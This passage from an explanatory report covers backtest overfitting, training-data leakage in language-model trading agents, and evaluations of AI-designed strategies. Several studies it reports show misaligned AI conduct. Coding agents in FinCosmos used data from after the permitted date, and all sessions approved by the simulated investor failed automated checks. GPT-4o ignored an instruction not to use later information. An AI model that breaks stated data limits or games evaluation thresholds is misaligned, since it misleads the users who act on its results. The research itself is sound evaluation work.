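| Equity funds, 2007 | None | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Mortgage ratings | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Short volatility, 2018 | None | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Equity funds, 2026 | None | Unknown | Moderate | Moderate |

The corrections described earlier, such as Bonferroni's method and the deflated Sharpe ratio, address only the first of these mechanisms. For example, they can't reveal the danger in the crash-insurance fund from the first section if the sample contains no crash.

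Suppose such a fund earns 0.5% in a typical month, with a standard deviation of 1%, but has a 1 in 120 chance each month of losing 80%. On average it loses about 0.17% a month. But a five-year sample has a 61% chance of containing no crash. In that case, the fund will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 and a t-statistic of 3.9. After a Bonferroni correction for 100 trials, the p-value would still be about 0.01. More data would help only if they came from a period in which a crash could have happened.

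LTCM's live record would have passed such a test, but a live record can include as few crises as a backtest. From 1994 to 1997, LTCM earned about 30% a year after fees, while safe government debt paid about 5%. With volatility of 11%, its Sharpe ratio was about 2.3 over almost four years, which gives a t-statistic of about 4.5. The p-value would still be below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 trials.

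Crowding can ruin a strategy whose historical profits were real. Good historical results may increase the danger by attracting imitators. To judge the risk, an investor needs to know how many others hold the same positions and how quickly they might have to sell, but past returns contain little of that information.

Leverage makes the size of an error matter more than its statistical significance. If a strategy earns μ a year above the interest rate with volatility σ, and an investor keeps leverage constant at *L*, the long-run growth of the investor's money above the interest rate is approximately

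*L*μ − *L*²σ²/2.

The second term is the growth lost to volatility, which rises with the square of leverage. For a strategy with μ = 5% and σ = 10%, growth peaks at 12.5% a year when *L* = 5. But if the true return is half the backtested one, as was typical for published predictors, growth at the same leverage is zero. If volatility is also 15% instead of 10%, the investor loses about 16% a year. The strategy would still be profitable without leverage.

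### Limits of case histories

These cases became famous because they failed, so they can't show how often historically tested models fail. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets estimated that there were 2,500 to 3,500 hedge funds in mid-1998. Most of those that reported to the futures regulator had leverage below 2 to 1. LTCM was the most highly leveraged of the large funds in that group, so its collapse is weak evidence about ordinary funds.

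Some quantitative funds have prospered for decades. D. E. Shaw has traded since 1988 and was up 16% for 2026 through October. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of 39% a year after fees from 1988 to 2018. Luck can't credibly explain that record, even if Medallion was the best of many thousands of funds. But these are also selected cases, and Medallion stayed unusually small for its success by returning profits and closing to outside investors, which most funds don't do.

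Crises also distort the picture of which causes of failure are most common. An overfitted strategy without leverage usually earns about nothing, and its owner closes it without attracting attention. A crowded, leveraged strategy can threaten banks, so governments investigate and scholars write about it. Overfitting is therefore likely to be much more common than these cases suggest. The broad samples in the previous two sections are better evidence of how often backtests mislead, while the crises show how much a user can lose when a model is wrong for a reason other than having fit noise.

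## Tests of language models on years they were trained on

A trading agent built on a language model collects prices and news, uses the model to decide what to buy or sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text up to a date called the training cutoff. If a researcher backtests an agent on 2020 and its model has a cutoff in 2025, the model was probably trained on accounts of the March crash, the recovery and the companies that profited from the pandemic. The 2020 data are then not out-of-sample, even if the researcher kept them out of every design decision.

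Testing a language model on years it was trained on creates a form of look-ahead bias that correct data cannot fix. A programmer who forgets a one-day lag can add it, but Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) explain in *The Memorization Problem* that a language model can contain later information even when every input has the right date. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that 50 reported splitting their data in time order, but a correct split does not prevent this bias if the model's training data covers the test years.

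### Remembered prices, hindsight and late documents

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, for figures such as the closing level of the S&P 500 on a given date. In another test, they showed it one day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they had appeared.

| Test of GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
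|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the index's move that day | 81% correct | 46% correct |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month and year of the headlines | 90% correct | 21% correct |

The direction of the move matters most to a trader, and the model's remembered prices gave the right direction on four out of five days before the cutoff. A small error in the price level is weaker evidence of memory. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues also supplied the two previous closing prices, the error after the cutoff was only 0.64%, because the index rarely moves far in a day, but the direction was right only 54% of the time.

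Newer models have also memorized how the prices of individual shares moved. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how various shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

A language model's memory of an economic statistic can mix the first published figure with later revisions. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the first published estimates of US economic growth. Its answers were roughly a weighted average of those estimates (two-thirds) and figures the government had revised later (one-third). An agent that relies on such memories in a backtest is using information from revisions before they were published, even if every document it receives has the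 correct date.

An agent can also benefit from hindsight without remembering any numbers. The 56 companies in Wang's tests are among the largest in the US today. Held in equal amounts, their shares returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A model that prefers companies it has read a lot about could gain part of that advantage. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model reading earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk.

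*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured this kind of hindsight by changing only the date on economic data. Each model forecast markets from a monthly snapshot of the US economy. Jia compared the share of pessimistic forecasts in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, with the share in 36 calm months. Adding the date widened the gap for all six models from the 2026 generation. When Jia replaced the true dates with false ones five and a half years away, the pessimism tended to follow the false dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the forecasts by false date than by true date. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, could recall past market outcomes, but showing it the date did not make its forecasts noticeably more pessimistic in crises.

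Retrieved documents can reveal later information even if the model remembers nothing. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. counts as known at the 4 p.m. close. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and sells it short after the opposite. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. With the true publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 1.03% each under date matching but lost 0.08% with the correct times.

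### Results before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates an agent's results, those results should get worse after its model's training cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published agents, all running on GPT-4o, on the shares in the Nasdaq 100 index. The tests covered April to September 2021, before the cutoff, and July to December 2024, after it. The market gained between 13% and 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one.

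Leakage would produce this result, but so could chance, tuning or ordinary decay. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2. The five agents were not five independent tests, because they used the same model, stocks and months. The designers may also have tuned their agents on earlier years. Strategies can decay even when no language model is involved, as academic predictors did after publication.

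Returns can also fall after a model's training cutoff because markets change. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents before 598 quarterly earnings announcements and after 409 share price drops that followed bad news, in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The study compared them with a rule that buys before every earnings announcement. The rule has no memory, yet it gained about 0.38% per announcement in 2020 and 2022 and lost 0.33% in 2026. An agent that always bought would therefore have appeared to get much worse after a 2025 cutoff.

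To separate memory from market changes, Wang had the agents make each decision twice, once with the company's name and the dates and once with both hidden. A change in the market affects both versions, so a gap between them that disappears at the cutoff is better evidence of memory than a fall in returns. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash showed this pattern. Before its cutoff, it earned 0.33% per announcement with the names and dates and 0.01% with them hidden. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% per announcement with the names and dates, and did worse than with them hidden. But for the other three models that ran on all the announcements, the two versions differed by at most 0.07%. The Gemini result had a t-statistic of 3.71, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's 982 exploratory tests.

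Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, and asked whether the company's shares would beat the market around the announcement. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff, which is too high to be chance, and 53.3% of the time for those after it. The later sample has only 137 announcements, so the 5.9-point drop is within the margin of error.

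The cleanest evidence that exposure inflates scores comes from *Profit Mirage*, which changed the model instead of the test period. It further trained two small models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while on data outside the training set it fell by about a fifth. Neither different market conditions nor ordinary decay can explain the gain. The effect may differ in size for commercial models, though, because their developers don't train them so narrowly on the test data.

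Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that if a model has seen the outcome, its answers alone cannot show whether it can forecast. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a genuine mistake or an imitation of what people believed at the time. The researchers also show that a short test after the training cutoff is a poor robustness check, because similar accuracy before and after may only mean that the second sample was too small to reveal a difference. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent predictive power depends on memorization. The test can help detect leakage, but it doesn't show what the model would have forecast without the leaked information.

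### When knowing the company is a distraction

Hiding a company's name keeps a model from using its general knowledge of the company, as well as its memory of the share price. Ren and colleagues describe a study by Glasserman and Lin in which GPT-3.5 judged whether headlines were good or bad news, with and without the company's name. Trading on the judgments made without names earned more, even within the training period. General knowledge of the company apparently distracted the model from the headline, which lowered returns more than memory of the outcome raised them. Comparing results with and without names can therefore understate leakage, because distraction offsets some of the gain from it.

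Knowing company names can also help for legitimate reasons. After bad news, the agents in Wang's study generally chose better shares to buy when they knew the names. For the agents that reasoned in several steps, this advantage did not shrink after the cutoff. Knowing what kind of business has had bad news is useful, and a human trader would know it too.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers often publish a training cutoff, but a model's usable knowledge may end earlier. To estimate where it ends, Jia gave each model only a date and asked repeatedly how the market had turned out. The measured cutoff was the last month for which the model still tended to recall an outcome. Seven models had both a measured and an official cutoff. The measured one was three to eight months earlier for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for one. GPT-5.5, for example, had an official cutoff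 of December 2025 and a measured one of June 2025. A likely reason for the earlier cutoffs is that people keep writing about events for years, so the training text contains relatively little about the final months.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure how language models' financial knowledge fades for more recent events. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. For each model, they fit the monthly scores with a curve that starts flat, falls and then levels off. The curve gives the date when accuracy begins to fall and the date when it reaches its lower level. The model's knowledge of the months in between is partial, so those months can't safely be treated as unseen.

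If a model's measured cutoff is earlier than its official one, the months in between may still be unsafe for testing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model may hold a memory that one question fails to draw out. Starting the test after the later date seems safest. Measuring the cutoff is cheap. Jia's full audit cost about $19 for one mid-priced model and $29 for another. But an audit applies only to the version and settings tested. When Jia ran one model at a different numerical precision, the estimated effect of showing the date fell from 19 percentage points to 6.

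### Remedies and their costs

Telling a model to ignore later events is easy but has very little effect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in various quarters. The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later ones. Crane and colleagues found that asking Claude to forecast as if it were living in the past made it only modestly less accurate than letting it use everything it knew.

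Hiding names and dates works better, but models can often work out what is missing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also named the right quarter and year 93% of the time. It even recognized a call from Ethan Allen, a furniture company, from remarks about production delays and a large order. Tables of numbers seem harder to recognize. Two of the models Jia tested named the year of an undated economic snapshot correctly only 9% and 20% of the time. Hiding names also removes facts a real trader would have, so the test no longer measures how the agent would perform in use.

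*Profit Mirage* recommends having the model write a trading rule as code instead of making each trade. Fixed code cannot look up prices the model memorized, although the model could write remembered names or dates into it. Training on the test years can also lead the model to favor a type of rule that did well in them. A human researcher who lived through those years has the same unfair advantage, but probably remembers far fewer details.

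Training a model only on text from before the test period prevents leakage, provided the text is dated correctly. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with one version for each year. A strategy based on the series' forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for strategies based on two models without date limits. Ren and colleagues infer that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The gap could come from leakage or from the dated models being worse at the task. Crane and colleagues note that such models are much smaller than commercial ones and lack some of their abilities. Training a series of them is also expensive, and the results don't show how well a leading model would do.

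Programs can check what data an agent receives, but not what its model remembers from training. Wang's program takes a recorded backtest, replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and replays the model's saved answers. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, later data has leaked in. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted, but only when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions. When they were at fixed points in the record, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The check takes little compute because it doesn't query the model again, but it requires a complete record of the agent's inputs and answers.

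Such checks matter more when agents find their own data. In *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents had to find out what strategy a simulated investor wanted, collect data from the web and build a backtest that used nothing from after a set date. The agents delivered the right strategy in only 25 of 120 sessions. In 10 of those they used data from after the permitted date, and in one more the backtest had look-ahead bias. The simulated investor approved 23% of all sessions in the study, including some by a model without tools, but every approved session failed at least one automated check.

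Testing only on events after the training cutoff prevents the model from remembering the outcomes, without changing the model or hiding its inputs. The researcher still has to date every document correctly and stop the agent from searching the web for later news. The main drawback is the wait for new data. By the end of November 2026, a model with a cutoff in June 2026 had only five months of unseen prices, and a Sharpe ratio measured over five months has a standard error of about 1.5. It takes almost four years of prices to show that a measured ratio of 1 is not luck, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model with one that has a later cutoff.

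Live tests have a similar drawback because each trading day happens only once. Wang notes that nobody can rerun a 50-day live contest for a model released after the contest ended.

Judging many separate predictions provides evidence faster than waiting for a portfolio's returns, but it still requires a large sample. In Wang's earnings tests, an agent had to be right about 54.2% of the time across all 598 announcements for the result to be statistically significant. Only 75 of the announcements came after every model's cutoff, and on those the agent had to be right more than 62.7% of the time.

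## Trials of AI systems that design strategies or trade live

AI systems are mainly used in trading either to propose strategies for backtesting or to decide what to buy and sell as prices and news arrive. In 2026 researchers published several large trials of both uses, including a six-month record of agents trading in current markets.

### Letting a model search for strategies

In a strategy search run by a language model, the model proposes a strategy, a program backtests it, and the model reads the score and proposes another. After a set number of rounds, the system reports the best strategy it found. A reader sees only that strategy's backtest, but every round was a trial, and each proposal after the first could depend on earlier scores.

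In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, propose 100 strategies for trading shares of large US companies, and a program scored them on prices from 2017 to 2021. The best one, which bet against recent price moves, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the companies in equal amounts. From 2022 to 2025, its ratio was 0.18 and it gained 4.7% in total, while holding the companies gained 40.8%. The strategy did poorly in this later period even though GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had probably read about most of it.

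The estimated probability of backtest overfitting for this search was only 1%, because the winner still ranked high among candidates that mostly lost money. (The deflated Sharpe ratio has its own blind spot, since a strategy that Gençay deliberately gave the next day's returns passed it with a Sharpe ratio of 35.)

### A threshold that counts the trials

In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) built the correction for multiple trials into the search itself. After every backtest, the program recalculates a threshold from the number of trials so far and the spread of their scores, using the threshold formula from the deflated Sharpe ratio. The program accepts a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold both when it is first tested and at the end of the search. Gençay set a minimum for the spread in advance, so the threshold is at least 0.88 after 100 trials.

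Gençay ran 53 searches, almost all with about 100 candidates. Of the 37 searches with the threshold, 36 reported no certifiable discovery, while all 16 without it reported a strategy. The table compares the median test-period Sharpe ratio of 16 searches of each kind. For searches that reported nothing, it uses the strategy they would otherwise have reported.

| What the search covered | Model | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
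|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| US shares | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Exchange-traded funds | GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| US shares, with data from company accounts | GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The threshold changed whether the system approved the strategies it selected, but it didn't lead to better strategies. In all 53 searches, the 95% confidence interval for the selected strategy's later Sharpe ratio included zero. This includes the one strategy that passed, which had a later ratio of 0.58.

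These intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction, so they rule out only large profits. An S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.67 over the same four years and would also have failed this standard. Gençay didn't plant a profitable strategy for the searches to find, so the experiment can't show how often the threshold rejects profitable ones.

A search may fairly often find a strategy that makes money in the test period but fails the deflated Sharpe ratio test. Gençay's earlier paper describes five shorter searches that all settled on the same kind of strategy. All five strategies made money in the test period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test. Because the strategies were alike and traded in the same years, the five results are closer to one success than to five. Holding the companies in equal amounts also had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60.

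The threshold is lenient in theory, because the best of 100 independent worthless strategies would exceed it in about 43% of searches. Gençay's searches exceeded it far less often, probably because many candidates lost money and many were near-copies of others. In the GPT-4.1 searches, over 60% of candidates had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with an earlier candidate's. The share was a little over 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

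100 trials were equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. Using the second measure would lower the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. A system that reports having tested thousands of strategies may therefore have explored far fewer ideas than that.

Searching is also cheap. A search of 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, and took 28 to 80 minutes. At the lower price, a million backtests would cost about $18,000.

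One rule stopped the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. It ended every search after eight or nine trials and cut the cost to about $0.10. Stopping early saves money if there is no good strategy to find, but it would miss one that the model would have proposed on its fiftieth attempt. Such a threshold can also be gamed during a search, so researchers should fix its rules before the search begins.

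### A holdout that opens once

Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, restricted access to the final test data. The program writes a permanent record before it opens this holdout for a candidate, and it can never open the holdout for that candidate again, even after a crash.

In one search, a language model proposed a rule for selling options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. The rule collected a premium on Mondays and Tuesdays, if the premium was high enough, and lost money if the fund fell too far by the end of the day. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the data used for the search, 3.34 on a separate validation period, and 0.26 on the holdout, which ran from February to August 2026.

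The rule came from the model's thirteenth run, so earlier runs may already have made the validation data a weaker check against overfitting. The holdout was also short, at half a year. If returns were normally distributed, a strategy with a true ratio of 3 would score 0.26 or less about 3% of the time over that period. The earlier scores were therefore almost certainly too high, but a true ratio of 1 would be consistent with the holdout result. The holdout still gave enough reason not to use the rule, since profit per trade had fallen by about 90%.

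Zhang reports all of the project's roughly two dozen campaigns, including those that tested ideas from other sources, and most failed. One campaign tested 232 simple rules on eight funds, and four passed the first stage. All four depended on the fund's return over the previous 20 days. Some bought after a fall and others after a rise, so the return evidently carried no information, and the rules had made money simply by owning funds that were going up. Three of the four went on to validation, and all three failed.

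Two results passed tests that Zhang had set in advance. Companies with a high proportion of their trading away from the main exchanges had lower returns afterwards, in every year from 2021 to 2026. The shares that fell most on days when the whole market crashed tended to recover. Zhang presents both as research findings, not as strategies ready for use.

A backtest can also score a strategy that differs from the one the model described. *ALPHAOPSBENCH* (2026) had a language model turn written trading ideas into code for prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. In controlled tasks, the code correctly carried out the idea in 35 of 180 attempts with one method and 20 of 180 with another. In the same project, 99% of scheduled backtests ran to completion, so code that runs and produces a plausible score may still be wrong.

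### Skill or market exposure?

An agent that makes each trade itself leaves no fixed rule to inspect. Its return also depends on how much of its money was in shares while the market rose or fell. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang separates the two with a regression on the agent's daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + *b*₁ × market + *b*₂ × size + *b*₃ × growth + *b*₄ × momentum + error.

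The four factors are the returns of the whole market and of bets on small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Anyone can buy these exposures cheaply through index funds. Alpha, the return the factors don't explain, is the part that could reflect skill.

Wang tested six models in 91 runs. Once a week, an agent received prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large US companies and chose up to ten to own. It traded through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 or the rising market of 2026.

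No run had a statistically significant alpha, but each run's alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so a single run provides little evidence. The average alpha over all runs was more precisely estimated, at −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return.

Wang also compared each trade with what the agent would have earned by trading a random company from the same sector on the same day. The average run was at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill. The agents tended to buy companies with good news, but the news score they received had almost no relation to returns over the following week. In a separate test, removing the headlines changed returns by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

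Random variation between runs was large. Two runs of the same model in the same period, with different random seeds, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 differed by only 8.7 points. More runs per model would average out this variation, but they would all use the same market history, so they couldn't show how a model would do in another year.

All six models lost less than the market in 2022, when an S&P 500 fund fell 18.6%, but they held only 44% of their money in shares on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% in 2020 with company names hidden, compared with 17.2% for the fund. This was a single run, and the model had already read about that year. According to the regression, most of its advantage came from growth companies.

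The agents were not generally good at timing when to hold less in shares. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and 42% at the end of June, so they missed much of the recovery.

Wang emphasizes that a simple trend-following rule beat every model's average in 2020 and 2026. But it was the best of five textbook rules in those years, and picking it after seeing the results is the same kind of selection that inflates backtests. In 2026 the other four rules earned between −6.5% and 4.9%, and four of the six models beat all of them. In 2022 five of the six models beat the trend-following rule.

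The agents were good at following instructions. When Wang told one to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points. An agent like this could carry out a strategy already shown to work. The study doesn't cover small companies, whose prices may react to news more slowly, or agents with private data.

### Two fleets of deployed agents

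Backtests of trading agents don't show what happens when many people use the agents at once. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their own company operated. They had access to every decision, and they report that neither fleet had any skill at predicting prices, a finding that does not favor their company.

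The first fleet traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Its agents all ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model and managed 3,505 user-funded accounts. They traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly as jokes or gambles. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. These results are a poor test of forecasting skill because fees of 2.3% per trade would have made it difficult even for a skilled trader to profit. At that rate, buying and selling with a whole account 15 times would use up half of it.

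These trials are better evidence about crowding. On March 1, 45% of the active accounts bought the same coin within one hour. Agents that share a model, a set of instructions and a view of the market can easily make the same decision at the same time, and a backtest of one agent would not show the effect of the others' trades.

The second fleet traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at current prices. It lost about $217,000 and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Four days is a short period, and the human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favor successful traders. But the simulation left out some trading costs, so the agents would probably have done worse with real money.

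The platform's design strongly influenced the agents' behavior. They typically borrowed to hold five times their stake in both calm and volatile markets, because the amount they borrowed depended mainly on a setting that users chose. The platform also showed agents the three coins that had risen most, and they bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not shown. A test score may therefore no longer apply if a developer changes what the platform shows the agent.

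Many losing trades had been profitable at some point. Of the positions that were ahead by at least 3% within a day, 49% closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculate that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. They tried 16 such exit rules on the same trades, and none would have made the fleet profitable.

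### Published agents over longer periods

Early research on trading agents reported much better results, usually from short tests on a few famous companies. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called FINSABER to check these results. They first reran FinMem, an agent with a memory of past news, on the same six months its developers had used, October 2022 to April 2023.

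| Company | Published return | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Holding the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

All eight reruns earned less than the published result. The original study did not give its exact trading costs, so differences in costs or in the model could explain part of the gap. But selection would also produce this pattern, and FinMem's developers chose its risk setting based on its return in the test period.

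Li and colleagues then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024, including companies that had since disappeared from the market. When they drew five companies at random for each period, 91 in all, holding the shares gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. With companies whose shares had recently risen, the ratios were 0.38 for holding, 0.10 for FinAgent and 0.03 for FinMem.

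The models had been trained on text covering nearly all of those years. Any effect of memory should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more convincing. Li and colleagues also found that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones. Wang's agents were similarly cautious but lost relatively little in 2022, so heavy losses in falling markets don't seem to be a general feature of language models.

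### What published studies leave out

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 18 papers on trading agents give readers enough information to judge the results. None fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, trading costs, or how they chose the final version of the agent. None corrected for the number of versions tried. Of the ten papers with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

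Some choices in these papers depended on information from after the test period began. The agent FinCon traded only companies with more than 800 news articles, counting those published during the test period. CryptoTrade, another agent, was tested on 2023 prices, but its developers justified their choice of coins with market values from June 2024.

Short tests make undisclosed trials especially harmful. Xu and colleagues give the example of a team that tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. The team has 12 options if it chooses a combination by its average result, but 60 if it reports the best single run. On half a year of data, the best of 12 independent worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.3, and the best of 60 about 3.3. Results from real runs are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but ratios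 of 2 or 3 are common in these papers.

In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) scored eight systems on five standards, such as testing on more than one kind of market and subtracting costs. No system met more than two. The most striking results, including a 405% return over three years for a system called HedgeAgents, were before trading costs. For an agent that trades every day, costs of 0.2% for each purchase and sale would reduce the annual return by about 50 percentage points.

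Nguyen and Pham also note that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss in a retest with costs and a slightly different period, which they see as consistent with overfitting. Chance could also explain much of the reversal, since two reruns over the original period ended 20 points apart (see the table above).

Neither review shows how much the missing information changed the results. Both teams selected papers by judgment, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. They also disagree about some papers. Nguyen and Pham say TradingAgents, a system of cooperating agents, controls for what the model remembers, while Xu and colleagues found no relevant disclosure. Xu and colleagues also count four studies with separate results for different market conditions in their text but list six in their table. The finding that nobody corrected for the number of trials is less open to interpretation.

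### Evidence in AI's favor

There is little public evidence that language models have added value in live trading. Nguyen and Pham list one system, QuantAgents, whose developers reported live Sharpe ratios of 1.76 to 2.02 on Chinese and Hong Kong shares, with returns of about 100%. The trial ran from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. A Sharpe ratio measured over at most nine months has a standard error of more than 1.1, so even 2.02 is less than two standard errors above zero. Shares in both markets also rose steeply in September 2024, and the reported figures don't separate the system's skill from that rise. Still, firms with profitable systems have good reason to keep them secret, so the shortage of published successes is only weak evidence that none exist.

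AI has a much better record in forecasting contests. Entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so neither memory nor repeated testing on the answers can inflate their scores. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

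*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

These results show that AI systems can make good predictions about events they have never seen. That doesn't guarantee a trading profit, because a trader has to be more accurate than the market price. If an AI system correctly gives an event a 70% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens already costs 70 cents, buying the contract earns nothing on average. Similarly, in Wang's study, prices moved by 0.40% in the first hour after news about earnings or company forecasts, and an agent that traded after that hour had no measurable profit left.

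### How far the results apply to newer models

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these trials. FINSABER used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and the systems in the two reviews mostly used models from the same period or earlier. Most of Gençay's searches ran on GPT-4.1, from 2025. Wang's models include some from 2026, but they are small or mid-sized, and Zhang's standard setup uses a very small model. Because AI forecasters closed a 20-point gap in about a year, FINSABER is weak evidence about what current models could do.

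A better model may propose better strategies, but it doesn't reduce how much luck inflates the result when someone selects the best of 100 backtests. If newer models propose more varied ideas, that inflation will increase, along with the chance of finding a strategy that really works.

Some evidence also suggests that a stronger model doesn't necessarily trade better. Barton and colleagues gave three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the same 416 situations recorded from their second fleet. The models' choices fell short of the best available action by almost exactly the same amount, about 2.6 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run, and one of the Qwen models cost $8. The situations came from only seven days of cryptocurrency trading, when there may have been little for any model to predict.

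## What the finance record implies for judging AI proposals on logged data

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a better way to choose treatments. The system proposes a rule that depends on forty measurements, and no doctor can tell from reading it whether it is an improvement. The hospital tests the rule on records of past patients, and the rule appears to raise the recovery rate. A retailer could test a pricing scheme the same way, or a government could test a welfare policy. Each would have to decide how much a good score on past data should persuade them that the proposal is an improvement.

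The argument for caution has four steps:

1. A score from limited records is partly luck.
2. The AI system, or the person using it, produces many proposals and presents the one that scored best.
3. Choosing by score favors proposals that were lucky, so the winner's score overstates its merit.
4. People who can't judge the proposal directly have little else that would reveal the overstatement.

None of these steps is specific to markets. Finance adds decades of evidence that the third step matters in practice, such as the 73% fall in the median bank strategy's Sharpe ratio after launch. But competition and changing markets caused some of the decline, so percentages like this one don't carry over to other fields.

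Several papers have applied parts of this reasoning outside trading. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cites the finance literature on selection bias and argues that the same statistics apply to language models that search for forecasting rules. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) applies White's Reality Check and Holm's method to prompts that an automated optimizer proposed. Extending the reasoning to hospitals, prices and public policy is an argument by analogy, not a result from these papers.

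### Ten thousand worthless proposals

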